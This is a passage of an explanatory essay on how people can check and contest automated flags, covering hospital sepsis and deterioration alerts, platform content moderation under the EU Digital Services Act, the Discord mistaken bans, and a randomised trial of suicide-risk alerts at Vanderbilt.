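*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model that Duke University Hospital introduced in its emergency department in 2018. A rapid response nurse watched a list of patients and phoned the emergency doctor about those at high risk, so the doctor heard about the risk from a colleague who could look at the record and answer questions.

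Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which shows its sepsis alerts to clinicians inside the patient's record.

| System | Who received the alert | How staff confirmed or dismissed it | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic index, RWJBarnabas | The rapid response team | The team assessed the patient and decided whether to intervene | Deaths among high-risk patients, before and after |
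| Sepsis Watch, Duke | A rapid response nurse | The nurse phoned the emergency doctor, who decided | Use of the system and delivery of sepsis treatment |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | The clinicians treating the patient | They entered in the record whether they suspected sepsis | Deaths, organ failure and length of stay, by whether someone confirmed the alert within three hours |

TREWS has the most detailed published results. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

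But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest. Those patients might have received prompt treatment anyway. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in a company that sells the technology.

A Korean trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, shares this weakness. Of 35,627 ward admissions, 2,906 set off an alert, and staff could choose whether to act on it. Among flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, could have been counted in the second group for that reason, which would make the slow response look more harmful than it was.

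Random assignment avoids these problems. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, that randomly assigned some units to use an early warning system based on nurses' real-time notes. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. This is better evidence that an early warning system can save lives than any of the before-and-after figures. But the trial tested the score and the staff's response together, so a hospital that installs only the software can't count on the same benefit.

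### A responder with time to respond

When the 74-year-old's score reaches 6, the alert should go to a particular person on duty. If it goes to everyone on the ward, each nurse may assume that another is dealing with it. If the first person does not acknowledge the alert within a few minutes, it should go to a second person.

Staffing is harder. Suppose a hospital gets 40 alerts a day and each takes half an hour to handle. That is 20 hours of work a day, but one responder on duty around the clock would still fall behind at times because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, patients will wait an average of an hour and a quarter, longer than the median warning time from the Epic index at Yale. Adding a second responder reduces the average wait to a few minutes, but that person will often seem idle, which makes the post an easy target for cuts.

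Hospital leaders describe the same difficulty in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Stanford's chief information officer recommended calculating how much extra work a tool will create before introducing it. At Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, software that searched old brain scans for missed conditions found more patients than the team could see. An executive at Penn Medicine doubted that hospitals should rely on human reviewers as their main safeguard, saying that people are bad at monitoring algorithms and that "there are not enough humans".

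A hospital without enough staff to respond to every alert can raise the threshold and accept more missed cases, or have someone screen the alerts first. At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, nurses review flagged patients' records remotely and pass their findings to the rapid response team. This saves the team time but adds a step before anyone reaches the bedside.

### Alert fatigue and suppression

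In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received in a patient encounter. Clinicians were also less likely to accept a reminder repeated for the same patient. These reminders were for routine care, not emergencies, so the size of the effect could differ on a ward.

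Staff act on deterioration and sepsis alerts at widely varying rates. In a companion study, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In the Korean trial, staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of flagged patients within a day. Even in New Jersey, most high-risk stays did not include a rapid response activation. None of these figures measures fatigue directly, because a clinician who examines the patient and rejects a wrong alert is doing what the hospital needs.

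Suppression rules can prevent repeat alerts without raising the threshold. DIHI, Duke's institute for health innovation, describes a separate ward alert that checks for new data every 20 minutes and pages staff if the risk is high enough. It then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. Without such a rule, a patient who stayed above the threshold for six hours could set off 18 pages.

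A patient can develop a new problem while alerts are silenced. If the 74-year-old sets off an alert at 2 p.m. because of pneumonia and starts to bleed internally at 4 p.m., a strict six-hour rule would block any new alert until 8 p.m. A safer rule would allow a second alert if the score rises sharply or a different measurement becomes abnormal. RWJBarnabas is now working on detecting rapid rises in the score, though its aim is to find patients before their score reaches 60.

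Rules that exclude groups of patients also depend on accurate records. If a patient has stopped comfort care and asked for full treatment but nobody has updated the record, the software will keep suppressing her alerts.

### Recording disagreement

When a nurse rejects an alert, the screen should let her choose a reason in a few seconds and add details if she wants. A rejection without a reason is weak evidence that the alert was wrong.

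In the earlier ward, 16 of the 114 flags were correct. Suppose a busy nurse closes every second flag without looking. She overrides about 57, of which eight are correct and 49 are wrong. Wrong flags make up 86% of her overrides, but this isn't evidence of good judgment because they make up the same share of all 114 flags. An audit that treated every override as a false alarm would also misclassify the eight patients who went on to deteriorate.

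Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* that prescribers overrode 52.6% of drug alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of the overrides and judged only about half of them appropriate. Those alerts are old and concern prescriptions, but the finding is a good reason to review a sample of overrides on any system.

Reasons for overriding a ward alert have different implications:

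| Reason the nurse gives | What it suggests about the flag | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| The reading was wrong | It may have had no sound basis | Correct the record and recalculate the score |
| Staff are already treating the problem | It was correct but too late to be useful | Review the timing and the suppression rules |
| She examined the patient and found no cause for concern | It was probably wrong | Check later whether the patient deteriorated |
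| The patient is receiving comfort care | It may have been correct, but the usual response doesn't suit the patient | Check that the care plan is up to date |
| She had no time to attend | Nothing | Send someone else and review staffing |

Managers must not punish nurses for choosing the last option. If they do, nurses will pick "no cause for concern" instead, and the hospital will blame the software for problems caused by a shortage of staff.

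If the nurse finds that the recorded breathing rate was wrong, she needs a way to mark it as wrong, enter the correct one and have the software recalculate the score at once. Otherwise the software will use the wrong reading again in the next calculation, and the developers may train a model on it. The record should keep the original value, with the name of the person who changed it, so that anyone investigating later can see why the alert went off.

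Clinicians will sometimes disagree about an alert. A nurse might call because the patient looks grey, and a junior doctor might decide over the phone that the alert is false. Neither should then be able to close the alert alone. The hospital can let either of them call a senior doctor directly and require someone to see the patient within a set time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that human oversight works only when a hospital defines who is responsible and when they can intervene, and that important decisions need a clear escalation procedure.

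### Checking the alert after launch

Once staff respond to alerts, the hospital can no longer measure the software's accuracy simply by counting how many flagged patients deteriorate. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, 14 of whom would deteriorate without help, and a quick response prevents seven of those deteriorations. The recorded positive predictive value will be 7%, half the true figure. If the team also moves ten of the stable flagged patients to intensive care as a precaution, and the hospital counts every such move as a deterioration, the figure rises to 17%, even though the software's predictions are the same.

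This distortion can harm patients when a hospital retrains the model. A model trained on the first set of records will estimate the risk for similar patients at about 7%. If the alert threshold is 10%, the model will stop flagging these patients, staff will stop responding, and the true risk will return to 14%.

A hospital can run the software silently before launch, as Dutta and Tuttle and their colleagues did, to get a baseline that the alerts haven't influenced. After launch, it can record how staff responded to each alert and compare patients on either side of the threshold, as at Stanford. It could also introduce a new version in randomly chosen wards first. Withholding alerts at random from individual patients would give clearer results, but it would be hard to defend once clinicians believe the alerts save lives.

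Override records cover only patients the software flagged. To find the ones it missed, the hospital has to start with every unexpected death, cardiac arrest and emergency transfer, then check whether an alert went off, when, and who responded. A missed case may result from a missing blood test, a threshold that is too high or a suppression rule. Each needs a different remedy, and a better model alone would not fix any of them.

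It is unclear how many hospitals do this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for ongoing oversight by clinicians after launch. This doesn't show that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", as Yesil concludes, because a hospital may have oversight that a study doesn't describe, particularly if the researchers wrote their paper soon after launch. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

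*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, states that nobody systematically re-evaluates most clinical AI tools after deployment, and that hospitals rarely have funding to do so. One exception is RWJBarnabas, which continuously monitored the performance of its index, according to Rutgers Health.

Someone must also have the authority to act on what a review finds. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals track alert and override rates, test and approve each model update, and remain able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after COVID-19 changed its mix of patients and the model began to produce spurious alerts (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). A hospital can do this quickly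 only if it has already decided who can switch the system off and what staff will use instead. For a ward alert, staff could use NEWS2 on paper, if nurses still practise it.

### Liability for following or rejecting an alert

A doctor who rejects an alert may worry about a lawsuit if the patient then dies. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians, from doctors in their second year of specialist training to experienced clinicians, about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. The physicians expected errors from badly chosen training data, mistakes in patients' records, and doctors in busy hospitals accepting the system's answer by default. They still considered their own clinical judgment the best protection for patients and themselves, but didn't know how the software would change what they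 needed to document or whom to tell about an error.

Mansi and Riedl point out that doctors who fear legal blame for rejecting a recommendation may hesitate to use their judgment, while those who expect blame whatever they do may ignore the software. Earlier research also found that doctors often misjudge their legal risk but change their practice because of it, for example by ordering extra tests. Ten interviews can't show how common these reactions are, and doctors have more time to think about a dosing recommendation than about an alarm.

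Potential jurors' views suggest that doctors have some reason to fear rejecting software's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave members of the US public descriptions of cases in which a patient was harmed. When the software had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. An urgent assessment is a standard response to a ward alert, so a cautious doctor has a reason to request one even when she thinks the alert is wrong. Each request takes up time that the team could spend on other patients who need it.

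Lawyers may use override records in a lawsuit, and a nurse who fears this might write a defensive reason instead of the true one. RWJBarnabas worked with its legal team on written guidelines stating that AI tools support clinicians' judgment and do not replace it. Such guidelines can reassure staff that the hospital permits them to disagree with the tools, but they don't determine how a court would treat a mistake. Hospitals should also tell staff who can read their override reasons and how the reasons will be used.

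### What patients can be told and how they can respond

Yu (2026) argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that patients should know where AI is used in their care, what it can influence and which decisions people still make. A notice that the hospital "uses AI" is not enough. On admission, the hospital could explain that software scores patients' readings, that a nurse or a team comes to the bedside when a score is high, and that clinicians decide on treatment.

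After an alert, the nurse can be more specific: "The computer flagged you because your breathing rate was recorded as 28. Have you just been moving around?" This takes a few seconds and may reveal evidence against the flag, since the patient can mention a walk with the physiotherapist that isn't in the software's data. The patient can also ask for a recount, a correction or a doctor's explanation of the next step.

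Yu also wants patients to be able to decline AI where a reasonable alternative exists. On a ward, the alternative could be regular checks by nurses without the automated score. In an emergency, a long explanation could delay treatment, so staff may have to act first and explain later. Patients who are unconscious or confused may need a relative or another representative to speak for them. Yu notes that patients, relatives, clinicians and hospitals may disagree about the use of AI, which raises the question of who decides.

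Patients also need a way to object when no alert goes off. In England, a scheme called Martha's Rule lets patients and families at participating hospitals ask a separate critical care team for an urgent review if they worry a patient is getting worse. They don't need to know the score or find a mistake in it. A daughter who notices that her father has become confused can call for help while his score is still 3.

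## What platforms need to build around a moderation flag

A hospital ward alert has little effect until someone goes to the patient, but a platform's software can remove a post or close an account before anyone checks the flag. The platform therefore needs a way to reverse its mistakes as well as find them. If it removes a user's post for quoting a threat, it has to tell her that the post is gone and why, have someone hear her side, and restore the post if she is right.

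### Before a moderator looks

The platform first has to decide what to do with the post while it waits for review. The rule for weighing errors can set different thresholds for hiding a post temporarily and deleting it permanently. If leaving a real threat up for two hours is four times as bad as hiding a harmless post for two hours, the platform should hide the post when the probability of a threat is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If deleting a harmless post for good is twice as bad as leaving a threat up for good, it should delete the post only when the probability is above 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67%. With these weights, a platform that uses one threshold for both will hide too few posts or delete too many.

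The 20% figure suits an ordinary harmless post. The warning is more urgent because the man wrote that he was coming tonight and the user's friends may need to read it within those two hours. The classifier can't distinguish a warning from a threat, but both are urgent, so the platform should put any post about an imminent attack at the front of the queue.

The first measure a platform takes after a flag should also be narrow, such as hiding one post, so that the user can still write to her friends and appeal from her own account. She may be able to do neither if the platform suspends the account.

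In October 2026 Instagram temporarily deactivated the account of No Kings, named after citizen groups that protest against President Trump. Meta apologised and blamed automated systems that took down accounts with very frequent posts, shares or comments, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). Spam networks produce that pattern, but so do protest movements in the weeks before an election. Temporarily limiting how fast the account could post might have contained any spam until a moderator could review it.

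### What the moderator sees and can do

A moderator who sees only "I know where you live and I'm coming tonight" will probably confirm the flag, even if the post quotes a man's threat to warn others about him. She needs the whole post, the replies under it and any message it answers. If users reported the post, she should also know whether they are connected to the dispute. The man who sent the threat has a motive to report the warning, and ten reports from his friends would add little evidence.

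Context may not help if the moderator's instructions are wrong. Meta removed two videos of sexual harassment on public transport, posted in India and Brazil in late 2025, although their captions raised concerns about women's safety. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, ruled that Meta should have left both up with age restrictions and warning screens, according to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*. The Board found gaps between Meta's published policies and its internal guidance, which appeared to require moderators to remove some images even when the post condemned what they showed.

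A moderator can follow such guidance carefully and still make the wrong decision, and the user can't find the reason in the public rules. Moderators therefore need a way to report bad rules as well as bad flags. They also need the authority to restore posts themselves and enough time to read each post in full.

The moderator's power to question a flag can't replace the user's right to appeal. A moderator can reject a flag before the user notices, and she doesn't have to persuade anyone. But her employer can limit that power with a quota or hand the queue to software. She also can use only the facts on her screen, while the user has the man's original messages and can supply them. But the user's appeal usually starts after the harm has begun, and it does little good unless someone has to read it and reply.

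### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to reply to users who contest moderation decisions. Its rights apply whether a person or software made the decision, and regardless of how seriously it affected the user, so a user who loses a single post can rely on the DSA without meeting the two conditions that make Article 22 of the GDPR hard to use.

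Article 17 covers any hosting service that removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The service must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the date the restriction begins. The statement must include:

- what the service has done and, where relevant, for how long;
- the facts and circumstances it relied on;
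- whether it used software to detect the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term it relied on, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

A useful notice would tell the user that software had flagged "I'm coming tonight" under the rule against threats, that no moderator had reviewed it yet, and that the rule allows people to quote a threat as a warning. She would then know to send the man's messages instead of a general protest. "Your post violated our Community Standards" would not give her enough information to do that.

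Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If her complaint contains sufficient grounds to show that the post breaks neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The platform must give reasons for its decision on each complaint. Qualified staff must supervise these complaint decisions, and the platform can't make them by automated means alone.

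People who report content can use the same complaints system if the platform rejects their report, so the target of a real threat can object if the platform leaves it up. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* describes a case in which, according to the Board, Meta automatically closed a report about an AI-manipulated video that ridiculed a health volunteer, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the video only after the Board became involved.

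Article 20 does not require a new reviewer, so the moderator who removed the warning post could also decide the complaint. A platform might also claim that an employee who approves a language model's answers in batches is supervising it. Platforms should still assign the appeal to someone else and show that person the user's evidence before the original verdict.

If the platform still refuses, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. She chooses the body and pays at most a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. The user can also go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but not from Article 17.

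An outside decision that takes 90 days comes far too late for a warning about something happening that night, but it could still be valuable to someone trying to recover an account she has spent ten years building.

### The Oversight Board's first decision on an account ban

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta had permanently disabled. Two posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third used a sexual insult against her.

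The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew before anyone reviewed the posts together. On the first review, Meta removed the insult but not the threats. It found the threats on the second review and disabled the account. The account also had almost enough strikes, or recorded violations, for Meta to disable it anyway.

The Board upheld the ban because it considered the two images credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouragement for others to do so. It found no sign that the images were figurative and no public interest in leaving them up. The user's large following made the threats more dangerous. Earlier penalties, including ten temporary blocks on live broadcasting, had also failed to change the user's behaviour.

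But the Board did not endorse Meta's general approach to bans. Slow review had left the journalist at risk and given the account holder fewer chances to learn from earlier penalties and change his behaviour.

The rules were also hard to understand. Meta stated on one page that users could be blocked from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, and on another that the threshold was ten. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for policy violations, but restricts live broadcasting before a permanent ban. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so this restriction has no effect on many users. The Board suggested blocking offending accounts from posting for a set period, which would be a stronger warning and still allow a mistake to be corrected.

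The evidence about automated bans was weaker. More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, and many came from people who had lost accounts. Some had received no explanation or had no way to appeal. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and many believed that software had made the decisions without human oversight. The Board acknowledged that many of these reports were anecdotal. People with a grievance are also more likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common the problem is. The case did not test automated bans, because Meta's internal experts had reviewed the account. The Board also had no statement from the banned user.

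Even so, its conclusions about appeals are sensible. An appeal is not effective if the platform runs "the same decision through the same automated process". Users should be able to give written reasons, and the Board suggested exploring labels for common defences, such as "it's satire". It also wants platforms to tell users what part automation played and to prioritise human review of borderline cases, especially when one violation can end an account. Banned users should still be able to see the reasons for the ban and reach the appeal form, which is difficult if both are behind a login that no longer works.

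The Board's proposals were guiding principles for the industry. The Board made no formal recommendations to Meta because the case was a pilot, although some press reports called the proposals recommendations. WMAR's *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook* reported that Meta had 60 days to respond, but that deadline probably did not apply because there were no formal recommendations.

Meta's statement, which also referred to "recommendations", welcomed the decision and promised initial responses after a review, according to Westfield's *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026). In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta credits the Board's guidance for more specific notices to users whose content it removes after formal government reports. Those notices would not help a user whose account Meta's own software closed.

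The Oversight Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, and it announced another such case on 2 December. In *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a human reviewer decided that an Instagram account's profile picture broke the rules because it showed leaders of a Romanian fascist organisation. Meta then disabled the account, which had posted nothing else. Human review alone therefore doesn't settle whether a permanent ban is proportionate.

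### The Discord bans

A platform's systems also have to carry out a reviewer's decision. Between May and July 2026, Discord, a chat service, wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one user claimed Discord had flagged a screenshot from the game Minecraft as child abuse material and permanently suspended the account.

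Discord's software flags images that resemble known harmful material. Discord did not name the method in its statement, but PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* cites a Reddit user's suggestion that it was perceptual hashing. This method typically reduces an image to a coarse pattern of lighter and darker squares, so a chessboard could plausibly match an unrelated picture.

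The grid-like images that made headlines caused few of Discord's mistaken bans. Co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy counted about 200 users banned over them in one weekend and about 8,000 banned since May over other harmless images, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). Discord's support team put the second group at about 8,200, so the total was roughly 8,200 to 8,400.

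Reports disagree about whether anyone reviewed the images. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, states that the flags bypassed human review. Discord's own statement, as GMX quotes it, describes a different failure:

1. The software matched a harmless image to known harmful material.
2. It should have paused the user's uploads during a review, but a bug made it ban the account.
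3. Staff reviewed the account and cleared it.
4. The same bug stopped the ban from lifting automatically.

Discord's account is the better evidence because the company could inspect the system, and it explains why the bans lasted. It is also embarrassing for Discord, since it means the company kept people banned after its own staff had cleared them. But nobody outside the company verified it in these reports. The two versions partly agree, because in Discord's account the bans also took effect before any person had approved them.

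Discord also claimed that staff always review flagged content "before any action is taken". This was not quite true even of the intended design, because pausing someone's uploads before review is an action.

The reviewers correctly cleared the users, but the bans stayed in place. The platform could have detected this fault by counting accounts that were still banned an hour after a reviewer cleared them. Any count above zero should alert an engineer. Staff could also regularly flag a test account, clear it, and confirm that it works again.

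Discord's overall error rate would have given little warning of the bug. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that the service has more than 200 million monthly users, so the 8,200 wrongly banned accounts are about 0.004% of them. But for the accounts the bug affected, the step that should have lifted the ban failed every time.

The cluster of grid images may have helped expose the problem, because users could see what they had in common. People banned over unrelated images since May would have found it harder to see a pattern. Discord said it had reinstated everyone, but Windows Central reported that X users disputed this in a community note.

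When a platform restores the warning post, it also has to cancel any strike that came with the removal. At Meta, strikes last a year and enough of them can get an account closed, so a strike left over from a wrong removal could contribute to a ban months later. The platform should also correct the label in its training data and make sure the classifier doesn't remove the same post again.

A platform can restore a post but still limit who sees it. Meta restored the Indian and Brazilian harassment videos but made them ineligible for recommendation, and the Board objected that this could undermine efforts to raise awareness. Restoring the user's warning achieves little if her friends no longer see it in their feeds.

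### What a reversal rate measures

A reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a platform changes. It can differ from the share of all decisions that were wrong, because users choose which decisions to appeal and the platform can misjudge the appeals.

| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Removals appealed | 3,000 | 4,500 | 7,500 |
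| Removals reversed | 2,400 | 450 | 2,850 |

The reversal rate is 2,850 / 7,500, or 38%, but only 10% of the removals were wrong. The platform might prefer to report that it reversed under 3% of all removals, which would make its record look much better than it is. Neither figure shows that 7,600 wrongly removed posts stayed down.

Clearer notices could improve the system but make its reversal rate look worse. If 6,000 of the users with wrongly removed posts appealed instead of 3,000, and nothing else changed, the rate would rise from 38% to 50%, but the platform would correct 48% of its mistakes instead of 24%. If the platform rejected every appeal, its reversal rate would be zero.

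A person who doesn't appeal may have accepted the decision, but may also have missed the notice, lost access to the form or expected no answer. The user in the Board's December case did not appeal, but that alone doesn't show whether the ban was right.

To estimate the overall error rate, an operator needs to review a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody appealed. If independent reviewers found 100 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the true rate would probably be between about 8% and 12%. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two in ten of the company's removals the previous month may have been mistakes. This estimate covered removals in general, not just appealed ones, but Meta made it itself, before it changed its filters and moved to AI review.

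A sample of removals can't reveal missed threats, such as the posts about the journalist, so the platform also has to sample posts it left up. It should count a reversal only after checking that the post or account is back. If it counts one when the reviewer clicks "restore", it will record failures like Discord's as successes.

The DSA requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The Board would also have them publish separate totals for accounts closed after one serious violation and those closed for accumulated strikes. Separate totals would be useful because a mistaken ban of the first kind can result from one misread post, while one of the second kind can result from several small errors that nobody appealed.

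### Scale, evasion and workload

Platforms can reasonably object that they handle too many posts to give each one a full hearing. If a platform removed a million posts a day and a moderator spent one minute on each, the work would take almost 17,000 hours, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the appeals would take far less time. At the 7.5% appeal rate in the invented example, three minutes on each appeal would take 3,750 hours a day, or about 470 people. That is still expensive, but the platform can assign its most careful reviewers to account closures and borderline cases.

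Some safeguards need hardly any additional moderators, because software can write a specific notice, compare a reviewer's verdict with an account's status, and record each step. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, Levi Beers accepts that moderation at scale is difficult but asks Meta to keep audit trails showing what triggered an action, whether a model or rule fired, and whether a person reviewed it. Without such records, a platform that receives a complaint months later may be unable to tell whether an error came from the classifier or a moderator.

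AI can also help with appeals. Meta describes its updated AI-powered account recovery process as faster and more consistent, according to WMAR. But consistency helps only if the decisions are right, since a model that always mistakes quoted threats for real ones would keep rejecting appeals that should succeed. It would be safer for software to compare the user's explanation with the post and move likely mistakes to the front of the queue for a person to decide.

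A second objection is that explanations help bad actors avoid detection. Someone who learns that "I'm coming tonight" triggered a flag can threaten his next target in different words. This is a good reason to keep some details private, such as the threshold, the list of image hashes and the signals used to detect networks of fake accounts, but a weak reason to hide which rule a post broke or which words broke it. People need that information to follow the rules, and someone who has made a threat usually knows which words were threatening.

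People can also abuse appeals by forging screenshots or claiming that their own threats are quotations. If the man sent his messages on the same platform, the user can report them, and the moderator can check the originals instead of relying on her screenshot. If he sent them elsewhere, the moderator has to judge how convincing the evidence is.

The DSA includes safeguards against abuse. Platforms don't owe a statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as mass spam. After a warning, they must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms should apply this rule carefully, because a user will also complain often if a classifier keeps wrongly flagging her posts.

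The third objection is that moderators may have to read more threats and look at more disturbing images under the same time pressure. An appeal form can reduce the work by asking for the relevant fact. If the user selects "I was quoting someone" and attaches the message, the reviewer knows what to check. Structured explanations also saved professional moderators a little time in Calabrese and colleagues' experiment. Many people with bad appeals will select the same option, so the platform should use the selection to direct the review, not as proof.

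The platform can also reduce the number of appeals by fixing the mistakes that cause them. If moderators keep restoring posts that quote threats, the platform can rewrite the rule, retrain the classifier, or send such posts to a person before removing them. It can then search for similar posts it removed earlier and restore them, even if their authors never appealed.

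## Flags for suicide and violence

Flags for suicide and planned violence are especially hard to contest because these events are rare, both missed cases and false alarms are serious, and the flagged person may not know about the flag. Wrongly dismissing a flag can lead to a death, which, unlike the removal of a post, cannot be reversed. A false alarm can lead to a needless police visit or forced hospital stay, which can also do lasting harm.

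Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. The operator refers nine of the ten to the police, along with one in 100,000 of the other users. That adds about 1,000 wrong referrals, so fewer than 1% of referrals are correct. By the rule for weighing errors, the referrals are worthwhile only if an attack is more than about 111 times as bad as a wrong referral. Many people would accept that a mass shooting is that bad. But this assumes the police stop every attack they hear about. If they stop only one in ten, an attack has to be more than about 1,100 times as bad.

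### What it means when nothing happens

Suppose software flags a man as a suicide risk, a nurse talks to him, and a month later he is alive and well. He may never have been in danger, the conversation may have helped him, or he may have been in danger but would have survived without it. So we can't tell from his survival whether the flag was wrong or whether the nurse saved him.

The same is true if the nurse did nothing. If the software correctly estimated his risk at 2%, 98 of every 100 people like him would not attempt suicide anyway. An attack that doesn't happen is just as ambiguous, because the person may have been joking, changed his mind or noticed the police.

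A death after a dismissed flag shows that the danger was real, but not that the reviewer had good reason to see it at the time. Anyone contesting one of these flags, or its dismissal, therefore has to examine the evidence behind the flag for errors, such as a wrong diagnosis in the record or a misread sentence.

### The Vanderbilt trial

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how clinicians respond to suicide-risk alerts. The trial took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where staff did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly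 chose one of two alerts for the clinician.

The interruptive alert was a pop-up window. The non-interruptive alert was a line in the patient's side panel that read "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to hover over it to see the message shown in the pop-up. Over six months, the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, involving 561 patients.

| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Side panel only (307 visits) |
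|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Walsh and colleagues describe the first result as an 18-fold higher rate, but 18 is the odds ratio. The rate was about 11 times as high. This difference is strong evidence that clinicians respond to an interruption and mostly ignore a line in a panel. A year earlier, when the same clinics had no alert, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of visits with similar predicted risk. The pop-up seems to have improved on that, though this comparison was not randomised.

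The trial doesn't show whether clinicians responded to the right patients. The notes contain no assessment for 58 of the 121 visits in which clinicians chose to assess after a pop-up. Some may have assessed the patient without writing it down, and others may have chosen to assess and then run out of time. Clinicians left only 27 comments in the pop-up group, so the comments can't explain most of the 168 visits in which they did not choose to assess.

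The hospital's ethics board waived patients' consent because asking for it could have prompted a conversation about suicide that the clinician had decided against. This was a sensible way to protect the experiment, but a patient whose clinician dismissed the alert could go home without knowing about it, and so have no chance to point out a wrong diagnosis in her record.

The trial was also too small to show whether the alerts prevented any harm. The researchers found no recorded suicide attempts, episodes of suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group within 30 days.

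It is hard to judge a flag from one patient's survival, but the absence of recorded attempts among all 561 patients is useful evidence. Their average predicted risk was about 3.3%, so if the model was well calibrated, about 19 of them would have been expected to attempt suicide. It is unlikely that clinicians prevented these attempts, because about ten of the 19 were expected in the side-panel group, where clinicians rarely chose to assess anyone. More likely, the model overestimated the risk in these clinics, the records missed attempts, or both. Hospital records can easily miss an attempt if the patient goes elsewhere or tells nobody.

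Overestimation would fit an earlier study of the model. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested it on 77,973 patients and found that its performance varied between clinical settings. They concluded that hospitals need to recalibrate such models before using them in a new setting.

If 0.5% of flagged patients would attempt suicide without alerts, and alerts prevented a quarter of those attempts, a trial measuring attempts would need about 44,000 flagged patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Vanderbilt's rate of flagging, researchers would have to screen nearly a million patients to fill both groups.

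### How software selects evidence from a text

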